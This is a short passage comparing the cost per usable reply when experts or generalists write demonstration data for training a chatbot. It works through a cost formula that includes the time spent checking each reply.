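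The accuracy figures don't apply to demonstrations, and voting doesn't help, because seven mediocre replies don't average into a good one. Suppose a reply takes 15 minutes to write, which costs $37.50 for the expert and $5 for a generalist, and that 60% of the expert's replies are better than what the chatbot would have written, compared with 5% of the generalist's. An expert then spends three minutes checking each reply against the chatbot's, which costs $7.50. The earlier cost formula divides the cost of writing and checking by the share of replies worth keeping, which gives $75 per usable reply from the expert and $250 from the generalist. The generalist would be cheaper only if more than one in six of her replies beat the chatbot's.
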